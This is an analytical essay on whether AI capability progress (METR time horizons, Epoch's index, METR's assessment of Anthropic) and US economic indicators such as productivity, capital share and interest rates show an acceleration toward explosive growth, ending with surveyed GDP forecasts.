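METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. METR estimates how long experts need for each task and runs the AI system on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the system's success rate to task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

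Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the measure with colleagues at METR. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and might have started growing faster in 2024. In an update called *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) added longer tasks and recalculated the trend:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
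| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

These figures suggest a large acceleration, but they depend heavily on which tasks METR uses. With the older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. Changing the tasks alone makes the trend steeper, because it lowered the estimates for early models (by 57% for a version of GPT-4) and raised those for recent ones (by 55% for GPT-5). The new estimates also cover only 14 models, of which 11 were the best available when they came out.

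Long tasks are the weakest part of the test. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. Its time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page tracking new models, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A further acceleration could therefore go unmeasured.

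The measured time horizon also depends on the required success rate. METR originally estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success but only 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data to find the longest tasks on which AI is more reliable than people. The length of those tasks doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. A doubling time on any of these measures is hard to interpret as a general rate of AI progress.

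### Epoch's index and its change of slope

The Epoch Capabilities Index is broader, since it combines many tests. In *AI Capabilities Progress Has Sped Up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, up from about 8 before, an increase of about 90%. A later estimate, with data to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024, so by this measure AI progress sped up once and then held steady.

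The two measures roughly agree. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a September 2026 guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion, cites Epoch's rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon. By that rule, fifteen points a year equals a doubling every four months, close to METR's figure for models since 2023. A doubling every 89 days would require about 21 points a year, which suggests that the 89-day figure overstates the general trend.

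### How to tell a change of slope from hyperbolic growth

Each doubling of training compute adds about the same number of points to the index, so the index behaves like a logarithm. A steady rise in the index therefore means that the underlying capability is growing exponentially. If that capability grew hyperbolically, the index would gain more points each year, and the yearly gain would be inversely proportional to the time left before the capability became infinite.

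A hyperbola can fit the change in 2024 as well as a single step up in the rate can. If the index was rising by 8 points a year in April 2023 and 15 in April 2025, the hyperbola through both rates reaches infinity in July 2027. Between GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), that hyperbola implies a rise of about 28 points, while a steady 15 points a year implies 16. Epoch's scores for the two models are 150 and 167, a rise of 17, which counts strongly against this hyperbola.

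Picking only a few models can make the same scores look like steady acceleration. The index rose by about 9.5 points a year from GPT-4 to o1, 11.5 from o1 to GPT-5, and 16 from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. A slower hyperbola is also still possible. The table shows how far the index would rise on each of the three paths, all starting at 15 points a year.

| Time from now | Steady growth | Hyperbolic, infinite in five years | Hyperbolic, infinite in two years |
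|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.5 points | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| 12 months | 15.0 | 16.7 | 20.8 |
| 18 months | 22.5 | 26.8 | 41.6 |
| 24 months | 30.0 | 38.3 | Infinite |

Suppose a new leading model comes out every three months and scores typically fall within about 2 points of the trend. Four more models would be enough to distinguish steady growth from the two-year hyperbola, and about six to distinguish it from the five-year one. With twice the scatter, ruling between steady growth and the five-year hyperbola would take about seven or eight. These counts assume that we know today's rate exactly. An error of one point a year in that rate would put the predicted score off by 1.5 points after 18 months, so the real test would take longer.

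### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The public index misses models that companies use internally before release. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's unreleased models, training compute and staffing. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, though 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace would not surprise it.

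According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR says that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

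Much of the evidence for a continuing acceleration comes from unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's finding but notes that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change in pace, could explain the data from released models alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October 2026. Three models are too few to show whether the pace is still rising.

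The comparison period may also exaggerate the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledges that progress between 2023 and 2025 could have been unusually slow, and that AECI measures tasks that are easy to check. A company catching up with its rivals can also double its own pace while the industry's best score rises no faster than before.

Readers cannot check most of the rest, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap, and that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

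Anthropic had been more cautious in public, writing in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

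### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the rise, its pace without AI would be 1.18, so its progress with AI would be about 1.6 times as fast. The same calculation with METR's figure for all developers, 1.4, gives 1.3.

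Employees report much larger gains. In informal polls in October, those who used Anthropic's latest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. If the answers were accurate, the main limit on progress would have to be computing power for experiments or the time that training takes, rather than researchers' time.

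Counting code gives an intermediate figure. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents existed, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate of the gain from Mythos Preview was fourfold.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies about research speed. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, and each piece of code requires a fixed amount of that other work. Then even instant coding could only double their code output. An eightfold rise means either that each piece of code requires less other work than assumed or that much of the new code is worth little. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

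The growth accounts provide another check on the 1.9-fold speed-up. If algorithms normally improve threefold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, and training compute grows equally fast, each supplies half of normal progress. For overall progress to speed up 1.9-fold while compute grows at its old rate, algorithmic progress would have to speed up 2.8-fold, which means algorithms improving about 22-fold a year. Even Anson Ho's estimate of tenfold a year would speed up overall progress only about 1.5-fold. Anthropic may have found improvements that outsiders cannot see, but this calculation makes a speed-up nearer the bottom of METR's range look more plausible than 1.9-fold.

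### Naam's case against an intelligence explosion

Naam accepts that AI helps researchers but thinks the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues found a much smaller gap. They estimate a 9% gain in research productivity per index point, which is more than half of the 15% they think is needed.

His best evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Their horizon at 80% success was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and the July horizon was similar to that average. If the horizon had followed Epoch's index, it should have been about 1.7 times the average in July.

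METR's benchmark gives far longer horizons. It put Mythos Preview at three hours for 80% success, and Naam extrapolates from index scores to about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The four-hour estimate is 16 times OpenAI's figure. Naam concedes that the tasks are not comparable, but he thinks the gap is too large for that alone to explain.

The flat trend is less convincing than the gap. Researchers choose which tasks to give an AI system, and they may choose messier tasks of the same length as models improve. The success rate could then stay constant while the models become much more useful.

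Naam also points out that Anthropic's AI takes part in or leads more than 90% of the company's research tasks but completes none entirely alone. This is good evidence against full automation in mid-2026, but much weaker evidence against a speed-up. METR learned that AI accelerates research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people, and a researcher who works twice as fast with AI assistance still does part of every task.

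He also claimed that AI progress showed no sign of acceleration. That was reasonable given the public data available in September, but METR's report weakens it. The two contradict each other less than they seem to, because OpenAI's records end in July and most of Anthropic's unreleased models came after that.

### More chips, a new method or better researchers

Growth in chips and algorithms can explain the steady rise in Epoch's index without help from AI. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, their combined effect grows ninefold, or about 3.2 doublings. At 4.5 points a doubling, that adds 14 points a year, the same as Epoch's recent estimate. The match is partly luck, because estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, which would add anywhere from 10 to 22 points a year.

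If computing gets 24% cheaper each year, tripling computing power in a year requires about 2.3 times the spending. With constant spending, the contribution from chips would fall from 7 points a year to less than 2, and the index would rise by only about 9 points a year even if algorithms kept improving at the same rate. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

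More chips could also explain part of the jump in early 2026. Todd warned in May, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that could not be repeated. METR is confident that compute growth did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, which counts against this explanation, but outsiders cannot verify METR's conclusion from the evidence it could publish.

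The most natural explanation for the change in 2024 is that developers began to train models with far more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from whether it succeeds. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, attributes the faster growth in horizons to this change and notes that reinforcement learning used only a fraction of total training compute. The gain from such a change can run out. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a laboratory's training compute and grows tenfold a year, it reaches 100% of the original budget after two years and can then grow only as fast as the budget does. The post predicted a slowdown in 2026–27, but Epoch's index had not slowed by September 2026.

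AI assistance is the explanation that best fits METR's findings at Anthropic, and its effect could grow. Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, expects AI research to follow the same path as mathematics, where AI improved very quickly because persistence is so useful. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in that conclusion.

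These explanations support different growth models:

| Explanation | What happens next | Growth models it supports |
|---|---|---|
| More chips and spending | Progress slows once spending can no longer outgrow revenue | Models in which investment drives automation, such as GATE; hyperbolic growth only if AI earns enough to pay for ever more chips |
| A new training method | Progress stays at a higher rate for a time, or falls back | Nordhaus's model with faster growth in A, or a task model with faster automation |
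| AI speeds up research | Progress keeps accelerating if the loop is strong enough, and otherwise settles | Cunningham and colleagues' and Tadepalli's models of AI research, Davidson's restored loop, and Jones and Tonetti's feedback from ideas to automation |

A twofold speed-up would not show that the third explanation leads to an explosion. Burtsev argues that to find out, researchers would have to measure the strength of the loop over several generations of models and allow for improvements that are lost along the way, for example if people cannot review AI-written code quickly enough to use it in the next model. Anthropic could measure all of this, and a company's pace of progress with staff and computing power held constant would be more informative than another year of benchmark scores.

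## What the economic indicators show now

Faster AI progress can cause an economic singularity only if it changes production, income and investment, all of which national statistics cover. The *Transformation Tracker*, which Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) introduced in June as the Takeoff Tracker, comes closest to rerunning Nordhaus's tests on new data. Some of its twelve indicators come from Nordhaus and the others are new. In the July update, six were neutral, four gave mild evidence of a transformation and two gave strong evidence. None gave evidence against a transformation, but the researchers saw nothing decisive.

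Two of the new indicators are network-adjusted capital shares. They measure how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of private capital across the whole supply chain. Suppose that for each $100 device, the manufacturer pays $20 in wages, keeps $30 for its owners and spends $50 on parts. The parts maker pays $20 in wages and keeps $30 for its owners. Capital's share is 60%, although the device maker's owners keep only 30% of the price. At 100%, machines would make the product, and the machines used to produce it, without paid labour.

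The table gives the July results and the models that predict a rise in each indicator.

| Indicator | July 2026 | Which models predict a rise, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Roodman's curve: already. Nordhaus, with σ above one: slightly for decades, then sharply. Hanson's model and task models: mostly near full automation |
| TFP growth | Neutral | Nordhaus: along with output. Jones and Tonetti: gradually, as machines take over tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu: not necessarily, since growth could reach 30% with constant technology |
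| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | All models of automation, and also any investment boom |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | Models with forward-looking savers: before growth rises |
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Nordhaus: from the start. Task models: whenever automation outpaces improvements in existing machines, and to 100% at full automation |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Task models: as the industry and its suppliers stop needing people |
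| Highest network-adjusted capital share of any sector | Neutral | The same, in whichever sector automates first |
| Information-processing equipment, share of business equipment | Mild | Nordhaus: from the start. Growiec and colleagues: when software takes over thinking and computing power becomes scarce |
| Software, share of software and R&D | Mild | Nordhaus: from the start, if software replaces labour easily |
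| Software and R&D, share of business fixed assets | Strong | The same |
| Energy consumption growth | Neutral | Models in which machines multiply: during the explosion |
| Electricity generation growth | Mild | The same, but earlier if data centres come first |

The network-adjusted shares are the most useful rows for anyone who expects a late jump, because they measure how close production is to running without workers. The share for electronics is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any sector is below its peak from earlier this century.

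### How the tracker defines a normal range

The researchers have to decide how far an indicator can stray before they treat the movement as evidence. They start by converting shares into log odds, so that a share near 0% or 100% can move as freely as a growth rate. Then, for each indicator, they

1. fit a straight line to the data up to 2019, usually from 1997, and measure how far and for how long the indicator tends to stray from it;
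2. use the result to simulate many artificial histories, and refit the line to each one to allow for errors in the original fit;
3. simulate the years after 2019 for each history, holding the trend flat at its 2010 level;
4. compare the indicator's latest one-year average with the same average in the simulations.

A result at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence for transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence. A result at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory. Twelve indicators that followed the flat benchmark would give, on average, 0.6 strong results, 1.8 mild and 2.4 contradictory. The actual results favor transformation more than this, although several of the indicators overlap.

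The third step largely explains the strong results. Suppose capital's share of income was 40% in 2010, has risen by 0.3 points a year since 1997, and has only a 5% chance of being more than 2.5 points above its trend. By 2026 it would be 44.8%. That is 4.8 points above the 2010 level, so it would count as strong evidence even though the trend hadn't changed. The same figure would be exactly average if it were compared with the extended trend instead.

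The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes both strong results as historical upward trends that continue without signs of abating. The researchers chose the method because they think a trend's persistence is itself evidence. This is reasonable as a test of Nordhaus's model, where the odds of capital's share can rise steadily for decades before growth does. But it provides very little evidence about modern AI, which did not exist when these trends began. The two strong results also correspond to the two tests that Nordhaus counted as positive in 2015, so they mostly confirm that those trends have continued.

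Holding the trend flat can also hide a change, because an indicator that was falling before 2019 counts as evidence only if it climbs back above its 2010 level. Labour productivity growth was much higher around 2000 than in the 2010s, so its fitted line probably slopes down, and a recovery from the low rates of the 2010s may still count as neutral.

### Labour productivity is up, but adjusted TFP is down

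American labour productivity (output per hour worked) is growing faster than it did in the 2010s. In nonfarm businesses it has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). But this is close to the average of 2.1% since 1947 reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) gives 2.5% a year for all businesses from early 2023 to mid-2026, well below the 3.3% of 1996–2004.

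The timing of recent US productivity growth does not fit well with AI as its cause. Productivity grew by 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, according to revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), a Polish newspaper report. In the year to the third quarter of 2026 it grew by 2.1%. Growth has slowed while AI has been improving faster, although two years of such noisy data are weak evidence.

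The latest quarter looks better, with productivity growing at an annual rate of 3.6%, and that figure is probably too low. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the quarter's GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3% after the productivity figure came out. Nonfarm businesses produce about 76% of GDP. If the whole revision came from these businesses and the estimate of hours worked doesn't change, productivity growth rises to about 4.8% for the quarter and 2.4% for the year. A single revision can therefore be larger than the difference in productivity growth between the 2010s and the 2020s.

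TFP growth is a better guide to technology because it leaves out the gains from giving each worker more equipment. But it still rises in a boom, when firms run machines longer and employees work harder. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* therefore includes a second version that subtracts changes in utilization, which is how intensively firms use their machines and workers.

| Annualised growth | 2025 Q3 | 2025 Q4 | 2026 Q1 | 2026 Q2 | Average |
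|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 4.6% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| TFP | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% | −0.3% | 1.1% |
| Utilization | 1.2% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| TFP, adjusted for utilization | 2.4% | 0.3% | −2.1% | −2.2% | −0.4% |

The same data show capital growing about 2.6% a year faster than hours worked. If capital earns 38.5% of income, Jerbashian's figure for 2020, this added about 1.0 point to labour productivity growth. Higher utilization added 1.5 points and adjusted TFP subtracted 0.4. Together, the three roughly account for the 2.0% growth in labour productivity. On these figures, productivity grew because workers had more equipment and firms used it more intensively, neither of which can raise growth indefinitely without better technology.

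The estimate that adjusted TFP fell by 2% a year in early 2026 is probably inaccurate, since utilization is hard to estimate and later revisions to output could change the figures. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* notes that economists recognised the productivity surge of the 1990s only when it was well under way. Neither measure yet gives strong evidence of a similar surge, but the signals were just as mixed in the early 1990s.

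Mistakes in counting hours could also explain some of the improvement in labour productivity. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) points out that many businesses include unauthorised immigrants in the headcounts they give to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau later corrects those headcounts using state unemployment insurance records, which leave these workers out. If the corrected data miss a growing number of workers but include what they produce, measured productivity grows faster than actual productivity.

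Most forecasts of AI's effect on TFP growth are too small to test with the current data. If adjusted TFP growth typically varies by 1.5 points from year to year around a known average, an effect of e points a year takes (3 / e)² years to reach twice the standard error, the minimum needed to stand out. Among the forecasts that MIT Stone Center compares, the extreme scenario of 2.1 points a year would stand out after about two years. Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points would take 19 years, almost twice the period their forecast covers, and Acemoglu's 0.07 points would take more than 1,800. The current TFP figures are therefore evidence against a very large effect so far, but they cannot distinguish a moderate effect from none.

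### Building data centres is not the same as benefiting from them

Company spending on AI already has a visible effect on GDP. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that business investment, excluding housing, grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020.

A data centre counts towards GDP while it is being built, even if it later proves useless. If a company spends $100 billion on one and $60 billion of that goes on imported chips, GDP rises by $40 billion, because statisticians subtract imports. If the company spends the same amount the next year, it adds nothing to growth. Investment therefore adds to growth only while it keeps rising. It can also take resources from other industries. Rainey says that data centres did this to home building, which fell at a 3.3% rate, although Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at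 brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes the fall to high mortgage rates.

The second effect, which growth models are about, comes when people use the new equipment to produce more. It starts small. Suppose firms buy information-processing equipment worth a quarter of their existing stock each year, and a fifth of the stock wears out. The stock then grows by 5% a year. Investment in this equipment grew at a rate of 37.4% in the third quarter. If that continued for a year, the stock would grow by about 14%. But computers and communications equipment earned only 1.3% of American income in 2020, on Jerbashian's figures, so the extra 9 points would add about 0.12 points to economic growth. The contribution would be larger if AI equipment earns much more than older computers did. Companies are betting that it will, but official productivity data cannot yet confirm this. In *US worker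 productivity surges in third quarter*, Mutikani still describes large productivity gains from AI spending as something economists and policymakers hope for.

### Why capital's share of income is rising

Workers received 53.0% of what American nonfarm businesses produced in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, which leaves 47.0% for capital. (In September the bureau put the second quarter at 52.8%, so it must have revised that figure upwards since.) On a broader measure, workers' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income from producing goods and services in the United States. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn't—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* says 2026 is on course to be the first year since 1929 with that share below half. The two figures differ partly because the first assumes that self-employed people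 earn the same hourly pay as employees, while the second excludes their earnings from workers' income, as Nordhaus did.

The decline began long before modern AI. Labour's share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and started to fall in 2001, according to a speech by Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve, reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). It has since fallen by 7 to 12 points, or about 0.3 to 0.5 points a year. If capital's share rose from 47% at the 0.47 points a year in Nordhaus's projection, it would reach his 80% threshold in about 70 years, close to his original date of 2100.

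Inflation accounts for some of the latest fall in labour's share, which equals labour cost per unit of output divided by the price of that output. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, businesses' labour cost per unit rose by 1.4% and their prices by 4.7%. The share therefore fell by about 3%, or 1.7 percentage points. If prices had risen by 2.4%, as they did in 2025, the same rise in labour cost per unit would have lowered the share by only about half a point. Workers may recover some of the loss when they next negotiate their pay.

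Nordhaus's mechanism explains almost none of the 1.7-point fall. In his model, capital's share rises when the economy uses more effective capital per unit of output. Over those four quarters, capital grew by 3.0% and output by 2.4%, so the ratio rose by about 0.6%. With σ at 1.25, that would raise capital's share by about 0.05 points. A task model with σ at 0.5 could explain the whole fall if machines took over about 2% more tasks during the year. But that much automation should have raised adjusted TFP, which fell.

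Market power is another possible cause. If a firm with few competitors raises its prices, its owners receive a larger share of income without replacing any workers. Corporate profits before tax reached a record 13.2% of domestic income in the third quarter, up from an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic. Hindustan Times also lists globalisation, weaker unions and the growth of highly productive "superstar" firms. Jason Draho of UBS, a bank, thinks competition could make it harder for technology companies such as the chipmaker Nvidia to keep earning huge profits. Part of the AI boom's effect on capital's share could then disappear even if AI continued to improve.

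Researchers could separate these causes by comparing industries. If automation is responsible, labour's share should fall most where firms have adopted machines that do people's work, and output per hour should rise there. If market power is responsible, labour's share should fall most where profit margins have grown, with or without new machines.

### Hardware is growing faster than software

Nordhaus found that software's share of private capital rose in 1990–2012 while computers' share fell. New investment now shows the opposite pattern. Boston 25 News reports that in the third quarter of 2026, inflation-adjusted investment grew at annual rates of 37.4% for information-processing equipment, 9.6% for software and 7.5% for R&D. Business investment as a whole grew at 12.7%, so software's share of new investment fell in volume terms.

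Shares of the capital stock change more slowly than shares of investment, because a year's purchases are only part of what firms own. By the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's measures, software and R&D together are still a growing share of business fixed assets, and software's part of that combined share has grown since the pandemic. Information-processing equipment's share of business equipment is back to a level last reached in the early 2000s. These shares are not comparable with Nordhaus's figure of 1.6% for software in 2012, because he divided by all private capital and counted software without R&D.

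The recovery in hardware doesn't clearly support the supply-side model, which needs information capital to gain share as it gets cheaper, because memory chips became more expensive in 2026. When σ is below one, as Nordhaus estimated for computers, a higher price raises spending on them. Price is only part of the explanation, since the volume of investment also rose 37.4%, which shows that firms wanted far more equipment. This rise fits Growiec and colleagues' prediction that computing power becomes scarce as software does more cognitive work, but it would also fit a rush to build data centres that turn out to be unprofitable.

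The software share may become harder to interpret. If AI makes programs much cheaper to write, firms could use far more software while its measured value falls. The share might then fall during the transformation it is meant to detect.

### Should the capital-output ratio rise or fall?

Nordhaus looked for a rising ratio of capital to output, whereas the tracker's researchers dropped the indicator because they expect the ratio to fall eventually. Simple accounting supports them if people's saving habits stay roughly the same. Suppose an economy invests 20% of its output, 5% of its capital wears out each year, and capital and output both grow at a rate g. New investment has to cover both wear and growth, so

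capital / output = 0.20 / (g + 0.05)

| Growth a year | Capital as a multiple of yearly output |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2.9 |
| 10% | 1.3 |
| 20% | 0.8 |
| 30% | 0.6 |

An economy that grew by 30% a year and kept the ratio at 2.9 would have to invest its entire output.

The ratio can still rise first, for example while companies build data centres that do not yet bring in revenue. The recent 0.6% rise would fit this early stage, but it would also fit overinvestment or a few quarters of weak output. The ratio alone therefore cannot show whether a transformation has begun.

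A fall would be more informative if it came with fast growth and heavy investment, because a fall alone can also mean that firms have stopped investing.

### Interest rates as an early signal

Most of the indicators can move only once AI has changed the economy or companies have started building for it. Interest rates could move earlier, because they depend on what people expect. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish have formalised this argument, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites their 2025 version. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. In a simple form, with interest measured after inflation,

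real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth in consumption

where γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1%, γ is one and people expect 2% growth, the real rate is 3%. If they were certain of 30% growth, it would be 31%.

Uncertainty makes interest rates a much weaker signal of expected growth. If people see a 10% chance that consumption will grow by 30% a year for the next decade and a 90% chance that it will grow by 2%, the ten-year rate is only about 4%. Even if the chance of 30% growth is 50%, the rate is only about 9%. A safe bond is most valuable in the futures where its owner stays relatively poor, so those futures largely determine its price. A rate within its normal range is strong evidence that investors as a whole do not expect explosive growth within ten years, but many of them may still think it possible.

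The tracker uses the yield on ten-year US government bonds whose payments rise with inflation. In July the yield was elevated but not clearly outside its historical range, so it counted as mild evidence. Other things could have raised it, including government borrowing and expectations about the Federal Reserve, which economists expected to raise rates in December 2026 because of inflation. AI investment can also raise interest rates directly, as companies compete to borrow for data centres. That would suggest that companies expect high profits, but they could be wrong.

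Expectations about AI could also push interest rates down, because people who think it will take their jobs may save more to prepare. The formula leaves this out because it assumes everyone shares in the growth. Bond investors also may not have thought much about AI. The argument for watching interest rates is most persuasive to someone who trusts investors to notice a coming growth explosion before economists do.

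### Delayed gains and unmeasured gains

A new technology can take decades to raise productivity. Heavy investment in information technology did little for efficiency between the 1970s and the 1990s, and the gains came late (Fortune, 2026). Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, also warns that transformations take time, and in *The AI Moment?* (Daly, 2026) she suggests looking for early signs in business as well as in the data.

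Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, and his colleagues have proposed that the statistics make such delays look worse than they are. To use AI well, a firm has to retrain staff and reorganise its work, an investment that accountants mostly treat as an ordinary cost. Suppose a firm with 100 employees moves five of them from serving customers to redesigning how it uses AI. Measured output falls by 5% with no change in hours, although the five are building something valuable. When the new system starts to work, output rises, and productivity appears to jump because nobody counted the earlier investment. Brynjolfsson calls this dip and later rise in measured productivity the productivity J-curve.

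The J-curve could explain a few years of weak adjusted TFP while AI spending surges, but it is unlikely to explain why a growth forecast fails for a decade. Hidden investment lowers measured growth only while it is rising relative to output. If it rises from 1% to 2% of GDP in a year, measured growth is about one point too low. If it then stays at 2%, output is still understated, but its growth rate is not. Hiding an extra point of growth a year for ten years would require hidden investment to rise by about 10% of GDP, which would be hard to miss in surveys of how employees spend their time.

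AI also gives people benefits that they don't pay for. Nordhaus's estimates of such gains, even after correction, were small compared with the growth a singularity requires, but they covered the internet before modern AI. GDP-B, another of Brynjolfsson's projects, is designed to measure these benefits by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up a product for a time. If 250 million American adults each required $40 a month to give up free AI services, those services would be worth $120 billion a year to them, or about 0.4% of GDP. If that value had built up over four years, counting it would raise reported growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab plans to use GDP-B to add an indicator of unmeasured gains.

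A much larger figure would show that AI had made people better off, but it would be weak evidence of an approaching singularity, which depends on people reinvesting what they produce. A free service that saves someone an hour a day may be very valuable, but it pays for new chips only if the person uses that hour to produce more or the company finds another way to earn money from the service.

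## What economists and forecasters predict

Interest rates are only a rough guide to what investors expect, so researchers have also asked people directly how fast they think the economy will grow. Many of the answers are hard to compare because they rest on different assumptions about how capable AI will become and how quickly firms will use it. The most useful forecasts either state those assumptions or give a growth rate and a date, so that readers can check them against what happens.

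### A survey with three scenarios for AI

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. The AI experts work at AI companies or on AI policy, and superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, and only two of the economists came from the pool of Nobel laureates and other well-known economists.

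Respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI ability by the end of 2030:

- Slow: AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

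An ability counts toward a scenario only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, whether or not firms have adopted it. On average, economists gave slow AI progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress a 13% chance, and the public gave it 18%.

The table shows each group's median forecast of annual US GDP growth, first overall and then assuming rapid progress. The last column gives the range from the median pessimistic forecast (10th percentile) to the median optimistic one (90th percentile).

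| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49 | 2045–49, rapid | Range for 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Even if AI progress is rapid, no group's median growth forecast comes close to the 30% a year in Davidson's 2021 report. The reason economists gave most often was slow adoption, as with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. If AI progress is rapid, they expect people to use generative AI in 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050.

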